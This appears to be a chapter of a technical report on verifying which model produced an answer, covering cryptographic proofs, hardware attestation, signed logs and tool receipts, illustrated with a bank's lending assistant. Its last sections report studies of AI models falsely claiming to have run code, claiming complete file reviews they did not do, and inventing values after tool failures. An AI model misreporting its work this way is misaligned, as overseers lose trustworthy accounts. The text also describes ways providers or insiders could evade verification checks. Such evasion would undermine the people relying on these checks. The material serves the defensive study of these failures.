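Freivalds' test alone doesn't solve the bank's problem because the checker needs both matrices, and one of them holds the secret weights. The test also doesn't cover the many other operations a model performs between its matrix products. Proof systems also use a random test chosen after the other side has fixed its values, but they let that side fix the values without revealing them.

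The provider starts by publishing a commitment to its weights, usually the root of a Merkle tree. To build the tree, it computes a short fingerprint of each block of weights, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one, the root, remains. Changing any weight changes the root. The provider can later reveal a single block and the fingerprints along its path, about 30 of them for a billion blocks, and anyone can confirm that the block belongs to the tree.

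A model can have a valid commitment and still be bad, so the bank has to connect the commitment to a model it has reason to approve. For an open model, the bank may be able to compute the commitment itself. For a secret model, it could run its acceptance tests through the provider's service and demand proofs for the answers, to confirm that the model it tested and the model it later uses have the same commitment.

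Next, the provider runs the model on the prompt and records the intermediate values, which together form the trace. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for open models that has to commit to about 600 billion values when Qwen2.5-32B processes a sequence of 16,384 tokens. These values do not fit in memory, so the prover works through the model layer by layer and recomputes values when it needs them again.

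The provider then commits to the trace and proves that its values obey the model's rules. Sable and many other systems use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier confirm the total of a very long list by checking a single value at the end. Suppose the provider has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims that they add up to 10. The formula f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

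1. The provider adds up the two cases of y and sends the result, 4 + 2x. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 4 + 6 = 10, and accepts the claim so far. It picks a random x, say 5, which gives 14.
2. The provider sends the formula with x = 5, which is 8 − 2y. The verifier gets 8 + 6 = 14, as it should, and picks a random y, say 3, which gives 2.
3. The verifier checks against the commitment that f(5, 3) really is 2.

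A provider that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 4 + 3x. At x = 5 this gives 19 instead of 14, so the provider would have to lie again in the next step, and its final value would conflict with the commitment. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the provider can avoid detection only if the verifier's random number in some step is the point where the false line crosses the true one. Checking the sum of four numbers takes two steps, and checking the sum of a billion takes about thirty.

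In practice, the provider puts the whole proof in one file instead of exchanging messages with the verifier. It uses the Fiat–Shamir method, which computes each random number as a hash of everything in the proof so far. The provider could still start over many times in the hope of getting favorable numbers, so designers make such numbers extremely unlikely. Solberg calculates an error of 2^−103 for each round of Sable's proof.

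Proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a prime number, so a false equation can pass if both sides have the same remainder. With the prime 7, for example, 15 and 1 have the same remainder, so a provider could claim that 3 × 5 = 1. Sable's prime is about 2^31, and some of the model's sums reach 2^30. Solberg therefore proves limits on every quantity, so that the two sides of an equation can have the same remainder only if they are equal.

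Finally, the gate receives the prompt, the answer, the commitment and the proof, and runs the verifier. The bank compares the prompt in the proof with the applicant's file, so a valid proof settles both the identity check and the input check. The gate returns "cannot tell" if the proof is missing and raises a flag if the proof is invalid.

### Soundness and zero knowledge

A proof system is sound if a provider has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted, whatever software it uses to make the proof. Soundness also applies to accidental errors. If a compiler bug like the one at Anthropic in 2025 made a server drop the most probable word, the provider could not produce a valid proof that the model had chosen the word it sent, because the proof's rules describe the model, not the compiled code. A proof system must also be complete, meaning that an honest provider's proofs pass.

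A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Without this property, each proof can leak a little about the model's weights. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would completely reveal a secret model's weights. This leak doesn't matter if the weights are public.

These proofs require an exactly defined computation. Ordinary floating-point results depend on the order of the additions, so a proof system replaces the model with a version that uses integers and a fixed rounding rule at every step. The provider has to serve this integer version, which is a slightly different model. In Solberg's tests, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most probable token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text, while a common 8-bit version agreed with the original at 95.5%. The integer version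 was closer to the original on whole tasks, scoring 81.8% instead of 83.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 88.0% instead of 88.6% on the GSM8K mathematics problems. A bank that relies on proofs should run its acceptance tests on the integer version.

### FlashProve

FlashProve is the largest published attempt to prove the output of a language model while keeping its weights secret. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. It was most likely released on Monday, 2 November 2026, the date given in Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* and Dixon's *What Is FlashProve?*. Enter.co's *FlashProve* also gives Monday, but Mint's *What is FlashProve?* gives Tuesday, 3 November,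 possibly because it was already Tuesday in India, where Mint is based.

The researchers tested FlashProve on an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model from Meta that has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. They started from a third-party release with 4-bit weights and used lookup tables in place of the steps that are hard to express in whole numbers.

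| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model |
| Requests that one commitment covers | About 16 million |
| Download for each client | 6.5 MB once, then one proof per request |
| Proof size for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Proving speed on one H100 GPU with 24 CPU cores | About 110 tokens per second |
| Verification on a CPU | About 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one |
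| Prover overhead | About 72 to 94 times |

Most of these figures come from Help Net Security, and Solberg's account of the paper agrees with them closely. Solberg also explains the limit on requests. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights for at most 688,127 batches of 24 requests each, or about 16.5 million requests, after which the provider would have to commit again.

The overhead is GPU time relative to vLLM running the same model on eight H100s. Ticong notes that the comparison is with prompt processing. Generating an answer usually takes more GPU time per token than processing a prompt, so the overhead relative to a complete request would probably be lower. A provider that proved every request would still need many more GPUs for proofs than for answers.

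Extra threads barely speed up verification, so a bank with a 24-core machine would do better to check 24 proofs in parallel, at about 21 seconds each, than one after another.

#### One token or the whole reply

The main benchmark checks only one generated token per request, proving that it is the integer model's most probable continuation of the text before it. If the answer to the loan officer has 100 tokens, 99 go unchecked. FlashProve also has an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply, and the researchers measured no difference in speed.

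That optional policy does not require every token to be the most probable one. The researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software with the integer model's top choices, and none matched at every position. Ticong notes that this shows a compatibility problem and is not evidence that anyone substituted a model. The researchers scored these replies but did not run the full cryptographic check on them.

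The result is less surprising given how often the two models differ on a single token. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit model have different top choices at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. If differences occurred independently at 6.8% of positions, a 100-token reply would match in full only about once in 1,100 tries. Real replies may be more predictable than Wikipedia text, but a single difference is enough to fail an exact check. Picking tokens at random, as most chat services do, would add many more differences.

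The provider can avoid the problem by serving the integer model itself and always choosing the top token. Otherwise it needs the looser policy, which accepts some tokens that are not the top choice and so gives a dishonest provider some control over the answer. Suppose the integer model's top choice after "1," is 2, and 4 scores almost as high. The looser policy could accept 1,420 even if the provider chose the 4 deliberately. A cheaper model could also pass if its tokens usually fell within the tolerance, so the bank would need to test the policy against likely substitutes.

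FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. Solberg adds that if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a proof of the shorter reply. A bank could miss a warning at the end of an answer this way.

#### What the Lean proofs cover

FlashProve uses Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also presents a verifier written in Lean and proves that this verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The Lean verifier is slow, so a faster one in C++ is provided for daily use. The C++ verifier agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof but has no formal proof of its own.

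The prover has no formal proof either. This matters less to the bank, because soundness holds whatever software the provider runs, but a faulty prover could leak the provider's weights or fail to produce valid proofs for honest answers. Anthropic also does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe exactly the same system, so someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code. The bank could use the C++ verifier at the gate and recheck disputed loans with the Lean verifier. The verifier it uses at the gate is part of its trusted substrate.

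According to Ticong, the repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artifact. Anthropic has announced no plan to use it in its commercial Claude services. In its earlier Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company explored a different verification method, so the release of FlashProve is not a commitment to provide proofs to customers.

### Proving a complete reply

Sable covers more of the answer than FlashProve. Its proof includes every generated token and the rule for when to stop. If the service picks tokens at random, the proof also shows that it used a seed the statement fixes in advance.

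On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU, Sable proved a 4,096-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, and verification took 18.8 seconds on one CPU core. All but 16 of those tokens were the prompt, but Solberg found that the work of proving depends on the total length and hardly on the split between prompt and output. Proving took about 50 times as long as running the integer model, and Solberg estimates the price at 6.4 cents at public GPU rates. The proof is 134.8 MiB, about seven times as large as FlashProve's. That size is acceptable for an auditor but awkward to send with every answer. Solberg plans to shrink it with a recursive proof, a short proof that the verifier accepted the long one, but has built only part of that system.

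Solberg works for a company that develops provers, and Sable competes with FlashProve, so their comparison calls for some caution. The two systems have similar speeds after adjusting for model size. FlashProve took 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token, and Sable took 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds on Qwen2.5-32B. Sable was much slower on a mixture-of-experts model, taking 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds. The older system zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds in 2024, partly because it ran on an older GPU.

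### Checking while the model writes

*Maverick* (2026) describes a delegation scheme in which a client sends the model's large multiplications to a server and checks the results as they arrive. The server produces no proof and does no extra work. The scheme is unrelated to Meta's Maverick model, although the tests include Llama 4.

A variant of Freivalds' test can make such a check fast. Let the weights be W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]. Before the session, the client picks a secret vector, say (2, 3), multiplies it by W, and stores the result, (11, 16). During the session, the client sends the server the vector (5, 7) and receives (19, 43). It then checks that its stored numbers and the server's reply give the same sum, and they do, since 11 × 5 + 16 × 7 = 167 and 2 × 19 + 3 × 43 = 167. If the server had returned 44 instead of 43, the second sum would have been 170, and the mismatch would have revealed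 the error. The check needs only a few multiplications per row, so it can keep up with a model generating one token at a time. Choosing the secret values from a larger range reduces the chance of missing an error.

Preparing the secret numbers takes the most work because the standard method reads the entire model, from disk if it does not fit in memory. *Maverick* reports a method that reads only a few rows of a matrix. With it, refreshing the numbers takes about 1.5 seconds, less than the shortest request in its tests. Peak memory use was 6.5 GB for Qwen3-32B and 7.0 GB for Llama 4. A client that has to read parts of the model this way can use the scheme only with open models, not with a provider's secret one.

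This design works well as a gate for a bank that runs an open model on rented servers. The server only multiplies, so the client can choose the tokens itself, and an answer has already passed the check when its last token appears. However, the bank has to run special client software and can't simply add the check to an existing chat service.

### Proving a sample of the work

Another way to save time is to check only part of the trace. The provider commits to all intermediate values. The verifier then opens a few of them along random paths from the answer back to the prompt, and recomputes the steps on those paths. Like the replay of random segments, this could expose a substituted model but would probably miss a single altered step.

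*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies random checks to the floating-point model that the provider serves. Despite the name, it is a separate project by one independent researcher, whose claims have not been reviewed. The serving software runs as usual and records values at certain points. After the answer is complete, a second program proves that randomly selected blocks of the computation lie within normal rounding error. This avoids the need for an integer version of the model and the mismatches between that version and the served model.

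Song also objects that integer proofs could compromise secrecy. A provider that serves a floating-point model will sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer because the integer model gives a different one. Whether the two answers differ depends on values inside the model that the provider wants to hide, so an outsider who sees many missing proofs could learn something about those values, even if every proof provided is zero-knowledge.

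FlashProve-Next has a very wide default tolerance of 50%. If at least half of the computation in a checked category is bad, each random sample has at least an even chance of landing on a bad block, and the probability that all 105 samples miss is at most 2^−105. Even a provider that tried 2^64 times would almost certainly fail. Below half, there is no such guarantee, so a provider could skip just under half of the committed computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would take 2,073 samples in total instead of 315, and proofs would require about 6.6 times as much computation.

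Song states that the guarantee does not cover small changes to the output, so an insider who alters one repayment figure could pass the check. It also does not cover some larger reductions in computation. For example, a provider could set the values for earlier text to zero partway through the model, so that the later steps look consistent. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing a prompt, though the effect on the quality of the answer is unknown.

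The measurements are also far from production scale. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with fewer than a billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time in a mode with weaker security. Song has not yet completed the argument that this faster version of the prover is zero-knowledge. In calibration tests on five models, the rounding limits rejected none of about 3.8 million honest blocks and rows. This suggests that false alarms are rare, but the tests did not cover dishonest providers.

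### Which designs can hold an answer before use

Whether a gate can wait for a proof depends on the decision. *Maverick* reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single request, which is one next token after a 1,024-token prompt. Verification adds about 21 seconds, so the loan officer would wait roughly 80 seconds, which is tolerable for a loan but not for a conversation. Batching uses the GPU more efficiently but makes each request take longer. A batch of 24 takes 223 seconds, so one H100 could prove about 9,300 requests of this size in a day. That might be enough for a bank's loan decisions, but a chat service with millions of users would need a very large number of GPUs.

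| Design | What the check covers | Weights | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, default policy | One top-choice token | Can stay secret | Auditing which model a service runs |
| FlashProve, looser policy | Every token, within a tolerance | Can stay secret | Holding important answers, if the tolerance is tight enough |
| Sable | Every token, sampling and stopping | Public | Holding important answers |
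| *Maverick* | The server's multiplications, during generation | Public | Holding answers in ordinary use |
| FlashProve-Next | Random blocks and tokens, with wide tolerance | Can stay secret | Auditing, if others confirm the claims |

Sable can also hold a complete answer, which takes just under two minutes for 4,096 tokens. This would give the bank a stronger guarantee about each token than FlashProve's looser policy, but the bank would have to accept an open model and slightly lower accuracy. No design in the table combines secret weights, an exact check of every token and ordinary floating-point serving.

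A provider can avoid most of the computation that proofs require by proving the outputs for only a random selection of requests. This suits a bank that wants to know whether the provider substitutes a cheaper model. The provider has to commit to its records for all requests before it learns which ones the bank will pick, or it could use a cheaper model for the rest. However, the bank may already have acted on an answer by the time it sees that the proof failed.

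## Hardware attestation and signed execution records

A cryptographic proof can take 50 to 90 times as much computation as producing the answer it covers. Hardware attestation adds far less because the server runs the model in the usual way and the chip signs a statement about the software it loaded, but the bank has to trust the chip and the company that made it.

The attestation statement comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware encrypts and isolates so that the machine's administrators cannot read or alter what runs there. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a typical arrangement for language models. Intel's TDX protects a virtual machine on the main processor, and Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPUs and the links between them.

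### From startup to a verdict

A gate that relies on attestation works as follows:

1. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the first piece of software before running it, and each piece then hashes the next. This is measured boot. The chip combines the hashes in a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite.
2. The serving program loads the model's weights, hashes the file and adds that hash to the record.
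3. The bank's gate sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce with a private key that stays inside the hardware.
5. A verifier checks the signature, the chip maker's certificate and the nonce. It then compares the measurements with a list of approved ones, called reference values.
6. If everything matches and the answer belongs to the attested session, the gate releases the answer. It raises a flag if a measurement is wrong, and returns "cannot tell" if it cannot obtain a statement or reach the verifier.

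A small example shows how the register records the startup sequence. Suppose the fingerprints are 12 for the firmware, 45 for the operating system and 7 for the serving program. The register starts at 0. At each step the chip multiplies the old value by 10, adds the new fingerprint and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97, which gives 12, then 68, then 8. If someone alters the operating system so that its fingerprint is 46, the values become 12, 69 and 18, and the final value no longer matches the expected 8. An attacker could get around arithmetic this simple by finding a last fingerprint that brings the register back to 8. Real chips use a cryptographic hash, which makes this practically impossible.

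The hardware measures the software present at launch, but the weights usually load later. The bank therefore depends on the serving program to hash the right file and then use that same file. *RFC 9334*, a general architecture for attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, explains that a verifier often judges an application on the assumption that the layers beneath it report accurately. A GPU adds a second statement to check, alongside the one from the processor.

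The nonce prevents a provider from reusing an old statement. A signed timestamp could do this too, but the IETF points out that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own. Even with a nonce, only the signature is certain to be new, and the measurements may date from a startup weeks earlier. If someone has broken into the serving program since then, the next statement can still contain the approved startup values. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, therefore treats the software's running state as a layer of evidence separate from the platform and the loaded image.

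### Tying the answer to the attested session

A genuine attestation does not show that any particular answer came from the attested server. A dishonest provider could collect attestations from a protected server running the approved model while generating the answers with a cheaper model on another machine. The gate therefore needs a link between the attestation and the answer.

A second key can link each answer to the program that the chip measured. At startup, the serving program creates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It gives the chip a hash of the public key, which the chip includes in its signed statement next to the nonce. The program then signs each answer with the private key, together with the prompt, the hash of the weights and a request number. Because the chip's signature ties the key to the measured program, an answer signed with that key can be traced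 to the same program.

If an insider changes 1,240 to 1,420 after the answer leaves the protected server, the program's signature no longer matches the answer, but the signature is valid if the model wrote 1,420 by mistake. Attestation can therefore settle the identity check and, because the signature covers the prompt, the input check, but not the content check.

The bank could instead use an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The IETF mentions that a server can put attestation evidence in the connection's certificate. The connection protects the answer on its way to the gate but leaves no signed answer for an auditor to examine later, so a bank that may have to defend a loan decision also needs the signatures.

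All of this assumes that the serving program signs only what the model generated. A program with a debugging command that signs any text would also have a stable measurement, and the bank could approve it by mistake. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to a program with the approved hash.

### What the bank still has to trust

Anyone who obtains an attestation key can forge statements. The IETF warns about this and notes that any keys used to protect attestation keys during manufacture need protection in turn. The bank cannot inspect the chip maker's factory or circuits, so both are part of the bank's trusted substrate.

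Since 2025, several research teams have shown that attackers with physical access to a server can defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD processors, and both companies have replied that their products are not meant to protect against such attacks. This is a problem for the bank because the provider it does not want to trust, or that provider's cloud company, usually has physical control of the machines. The IETF describes a partial remedy, which is to accept statements only from particular devices in a physically secure place instead of from every device a manufacturer has certified, though someone then has to inspect that place.

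The reference values also need a trustworthy source. Each update to the firmware, the GPU driver or the serving program changes a measurement. If the bank doesn't approve the new value in time, its gate will flag every sound answer after the update. If the bank automatically approves whatever the provider publishes, the provider can get any program approved.

An approved program can also be faulty. In 2025, a compiler bug affected Anthropic's service while the servers were running the code the company had released. Unlike a cryptographic proof, attestation would not have exposed the bug if the reference value had come from that release.

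### Speed and model size

Recent measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to nearly 40%, and much of the difference comes from software settings. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on a rented server with one GPU. Asad and Grunseid used a newer server with up to eight GPUs.

| GPUs and settings | Model | Loss of throughput |
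|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | About 0% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Four B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.8–3.6% |

The H100 paper reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference in speed by the confidential server's speed, while the table divides by the ordinary server's speed, as is usual. Users of the confidential server also waited 22–28% longer for the first token, and with the larger model that server reached its maximum load earlier. The researchers switched off Secure Boot, which checks startup code, so they measured performance without claiming that the setup was fully secure.

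Asad and Grunseid traced most of the slowdown on a single GPU to small communication delays. The processor sends the GPU many commands for each step of generation, and each command takes about 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel. In one test with vLLM, a step needed about 185 commands, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to the usual 4.5, and throughput fell by a third. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a single unit removes most of this delay. The standard software in the table also stopped after each token to copy it back to the processor, and a patch fixed that. Both work at Confidential.ai, so it would be useful for someone else to reproduce the low figures.

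A model too large for one GPU loses further performance because its GPUs have to exchange intermediate results over encrypted links. Direct transfers over these links lost 11–18% of their bandwidth, and small messages took about four times as long. The performance loss depends heavily on how the operator divides the model. When MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four GPUs with its attention calculations split between pairs of them, the loss grew from 9.0% for prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for prompts of about 32,000. Qwen3.5-397B ran without that split, and its loss shrank from 11.1% to 1.9%. These tests used short answers of 256 tokens, which make the relative loss look higher.

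All the B200 results come from one server with eight GPUs and about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, and the largest model tested had 397 billion parameters. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 2,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, so it would have to run on several servers. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode makes communication between servers harder, but they did not measure this. They also left out startup and attestation time. A gate that attests once per session can spread that delay over many answers.

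### Whether the attested file contains the approved model

An attestation can include the hash of the weights file, but the bank still has to know which model that file contains. Model signing is meant to help with this. A developer signs the hashes of the files it releases, so anyone can check that a downloaded file is unchanged. But many people run a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Someone other than the developer usually makes this copy, so the developer's signature does not cover it.

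Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied how many quantized models an outsider could check by rebuilding them from the originals. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the Hugging Face website that use GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers. Two had no suitable file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For each, they examined the header of a representative file and the model card, which is the publisher's description. They looked for the full-precision weights, any calibration data, the version of the quantization program and the environment in which the publisher built it.

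None of the 198 repositories disclosed everything the test required. The weights and any calibration data were available for 148, and 19 cards named the release of the quantization program. No file or card gave the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings. GGUF has no standard field for this information, so the files could not have passed that part of the test. The result measures missing disclosure and does not mean that anyone had altered the models or that nobody could rebuild them.

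To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. Using the information on the cards, they reproduced one file exactly. After they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven on x86 processors and five on ARM processors. The eighth file came from an older release, and they never found the publisher's settings.

One missing detail was which parts of the model the publisher had kept at higher precision. The other was whether the compiler combined a multiplication and an addition into one operation. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 gives 5.61 after rounding, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. If the machine does both steps before it rounds, it gets 0.0088. A difference like this can change which of two closely matched scaling factors the program chooses, and therefore which weights it stores.

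Calibration data caused a further problem. Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's calibration statistics from the text the publisher had used. None of the 186 sets of values exactly matched the publisher's, and using the recomputed values changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file and include its hash in a signed record.

A verifier could tolerate small differences, but a dishonest publisher could hide changes among them. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a tolerance wide enough to accept the differences between five known pairs of build environments would have missed up to about two million small, randomly scattered edits. More worryingly, targeted edits evaded all three statistical tests and made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

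Liu and Tsai recommend exact rebuilding instead. A single compiler setting made the main quantized formats identical on the two platforms they tested, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked. As of September 2026, the setting was not the default in llama.cpp, the quantization program. If publishers used the setting and signed a list of all their inputs, independent rebuilders could compare hashes. A signature on the quantized file alone would identify the publisher but would not connect the file to the original model.

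The bank can avoid some of this by running its acceptance tests on the exact quantized file and approving that file's hash. Its tests could still miss a change designed to stay hidden. Rebuilding the file from the original weights would not help if those weights were already malicious, because a correct conversion would produce a matching file.

### A common format for execution records

An auditor reviewing a loan decision may need the attestation, the model's hash, the rules in force and the list of tool calls. TRACE (Trust Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a draft specification that combines such records in one signed file. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would provide neutral governance for the specification.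 TRACE is unrelated to TRACER, the system for checking citations of tool calls.

The format reuses existing standards, including EAT for attestation claims, SLSA for how a program was built, and SCITT for public registration. The table lists the main parts of the published example and what each leaves unresolved.

| Part of the record | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, version and hash of the weights | Whether the file is the model its name suggests |
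| Runtime | Type of chip and measurement of the software | What has happened to the software since startup |
| Policy | Hash of the rules and whether the system enforces them | Whether the rules are sensible |
| Tool transcript | Hash of the transcript and number of calls | Calls that bypassed the recorder |
| Build provenance | The builder and a hash | Whether the source code is correct |
| Appraisal | The verifier's verdict and the policy behind it | Whether the verifier deserves trust |
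| Registry link | Address of an entry in a public register | Whether the entry was true when someone made it |

Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the format takes its roles from RFC 9334. The attester, which is the server running the AI system, produces evidence, the verifier judges it, and the relying party, here the bank's gate, acts on the verdict. In the IETF's passport model, the server gets a verdict from the verifier and shows it to the bank like a passport. In the background-check model, the server gives the evidence to the bank, which forwards it to a verifier. The example record resembles a passport because it already contains a verdict. A cautious bank would accept that verdict only from a verifier it had chosen, since a provider's appraisal of its own servers would add little assurance.

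A valid record gives the bank evidence that a measured program on a particular kind of chip reported certain rules and tool calls. Whether it is also evidence about the model depends on where the model ran. The example names a Claude model and an AMD processor. If the agent's software ran on that processor but called the model over the internet, the chip measured only the agent's software, and the weights hash would be a claim from outside the chip.

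The example record in TRACE has an issue time but no nonce and no hash of the final answer. It would remain valid even if the lending assistant's tool transcript correctly contained 1,240 and the loan officer received 1,420. The record does include a public key, so an application could link each answer to the record by signing the answer with the matching private key. The issue time falls on 23 June 2025, but the date in the registry link is one year later. This is probably a mistake in the illustration, but a gate that checked for recent evidence would have to reject such a record.

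The format can prove only what the measured software recorded, so OPAQUE's chief executive overstated its reach when telling Infosecurity Magazine that wide use would let people prove what AI agents actually did. The companies behind the format sell the chips and services it requires, which makes independent testing more important. Version 0.1 is a developer preview, and its developers warn of incompatible changes before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation's announcement named an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the group from their statements.

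### Signed logs and the EU's logging rules

An append-only log makes later changes visible. In a simple version, each entry contains a hash of the one before it. If the first entry records the calculator's 1,240 and an insider changes it to 1,420, the entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the second entry. An insider who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash or delete the most recent entries, so someone outside the company should keep a copy of the latest hash, for example in a public register.

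An intact log can still be incomplete, as Khare notes about AgentTrace, a tool that records the sessions of AI agents. A recorder placed between an agent and its tools misses any request that takes another route. Signatures and hashes do not solve this, because they protect only the entries that reached the log. They also do not show whether those entries are true.

The bank can reduce this problem by comparing independent records. If the calculator's log contains four calls and the agent's transcript contains three, one is missing from the transcript. The bank can also set up its tools to refuse any request that does not come through the recorder. Neither measure detects calls to tools the bank does not know about.

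Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the organisation that uses the system. Article 12 does not mention signatures, hash chains or attestation, so a company could comply and still keep logs that its own staff can rewrite.

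The Act generally treats systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, so these rules would probably cover the lending assistant. They were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by existing EU product-safety law.

### Why a watermark is weaker evidence

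Some developers watermark generated text with a statistical pattern in the choice of words, which a detector can find with a secret key. One design replaces the random noise used to pick each token with noise computed from the key and the preceding words. A detected watermark suggests that the text came from a service that uses the key. It does not identify the weights, the software or the prompt, and a provider could use the same key for several models.

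Watermark detection needs enough text for the pattern to stand out, whereas a signature can cover a one-word answer. Paraphrasing can remove a watermark, but a small edit leaves most of it in place. If someone changed 1,240 to 1,420 in a long watermarked reply, the detector would probably still recognise the text, while a signature made before the change would no longer match.

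## Checking the content of an answer against tool records and proofs

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests by the nonprofit lab Transluce, OpenAI's model claimed to have run code it could not run. In one conversation, the model said it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer.

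To catch the false claim, a monitor has to compare it with a record of the tool calls that took place, because an attestation or a cryptographic proof would only have confirmed that o3 wrote it. The lending assistant fails this content check when it writes 1,420 instead of the calculator's 1,240.

### How often models report work they did not do

Newer models still misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five jobs that each required reading a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. They used the tool calls to identify which files each agent had read, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the model. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the final report explicitly claimed a full review,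 and in another 27.5% it did not mention the missed files.

Explicit false claims ranged from 10% of incomplete runs for Grok-4.6 to 74% for Qwen3.8-27B. In another 66% of its incomplete runs, Grok-4.6 did not mention that the work was incomplete. OpenAI had blamed o3's false claims on training that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it began to reward honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a full review in 48% of their incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates for everyday work may be lower.

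A monitor with a complete record of file reads could catch the lending assistant if it claimed to have reviewed twelve bank statements after opening only seven. If the assistant didn't mention the other five, the monitor would have no claim to check. To catch that omission, the bank would have to require the assistant to report in every answer how many statements it reviewed, or count the opened files itself.

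Invented code runs seem to be rarer. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, confirmed ten such cases, eight from ClimateGPT models and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. They found none in frontier models, but they searched only the wording of the responses and could have missed some. They also describe a subtler error on a pollution problem that required Turner's coefficients. According to its answer, GPT-5.5 used them, but its calculation used a different set. A record that the code ran would not reveal this error, so a monitor would have to compare the formula in the code with the description in the answer.

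Models also invent values when a tool fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents did this in 10% of cases with a neutral prompt and 14% with a prompt typical of deployed systems. The rate was 30–47% when a tool reported success but withheld the value for lack of permission. In the bank's case, the record system might return "OK" with the income field blank, and the assistant might fill in an income. A monitor that checked only whether the call succeeded would pass this answer.

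Some fabrication comes from the software around the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong runs in which commercial models made no tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in a single response, and the software accepted the answer before running the tool. These were mostly older models, but the software should stop any model after a tool request and wait for the result.

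### Tool receipts

A language model can only ask for a tool call. The surrounding software, called the runtime, makes the call and receives the result, so it can keep a record that doesn't depend on the model's account. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses this in a system called NabaOS. In the lending example, it would work as follows:

1. The assistant asks the runtime to run the affordability calculator on the applicant's file.
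2. The runtime runs the calculator, which returns 1,240, and writes a receipt. The receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and the raw output, the time, the number of results and a short list of facts, here "maximum monthly repayment: 1,240".
3. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
4. It gives the model the result and the receipt's identifier, and tells it to label each factual claim with the type of source and the receipt that supports it.
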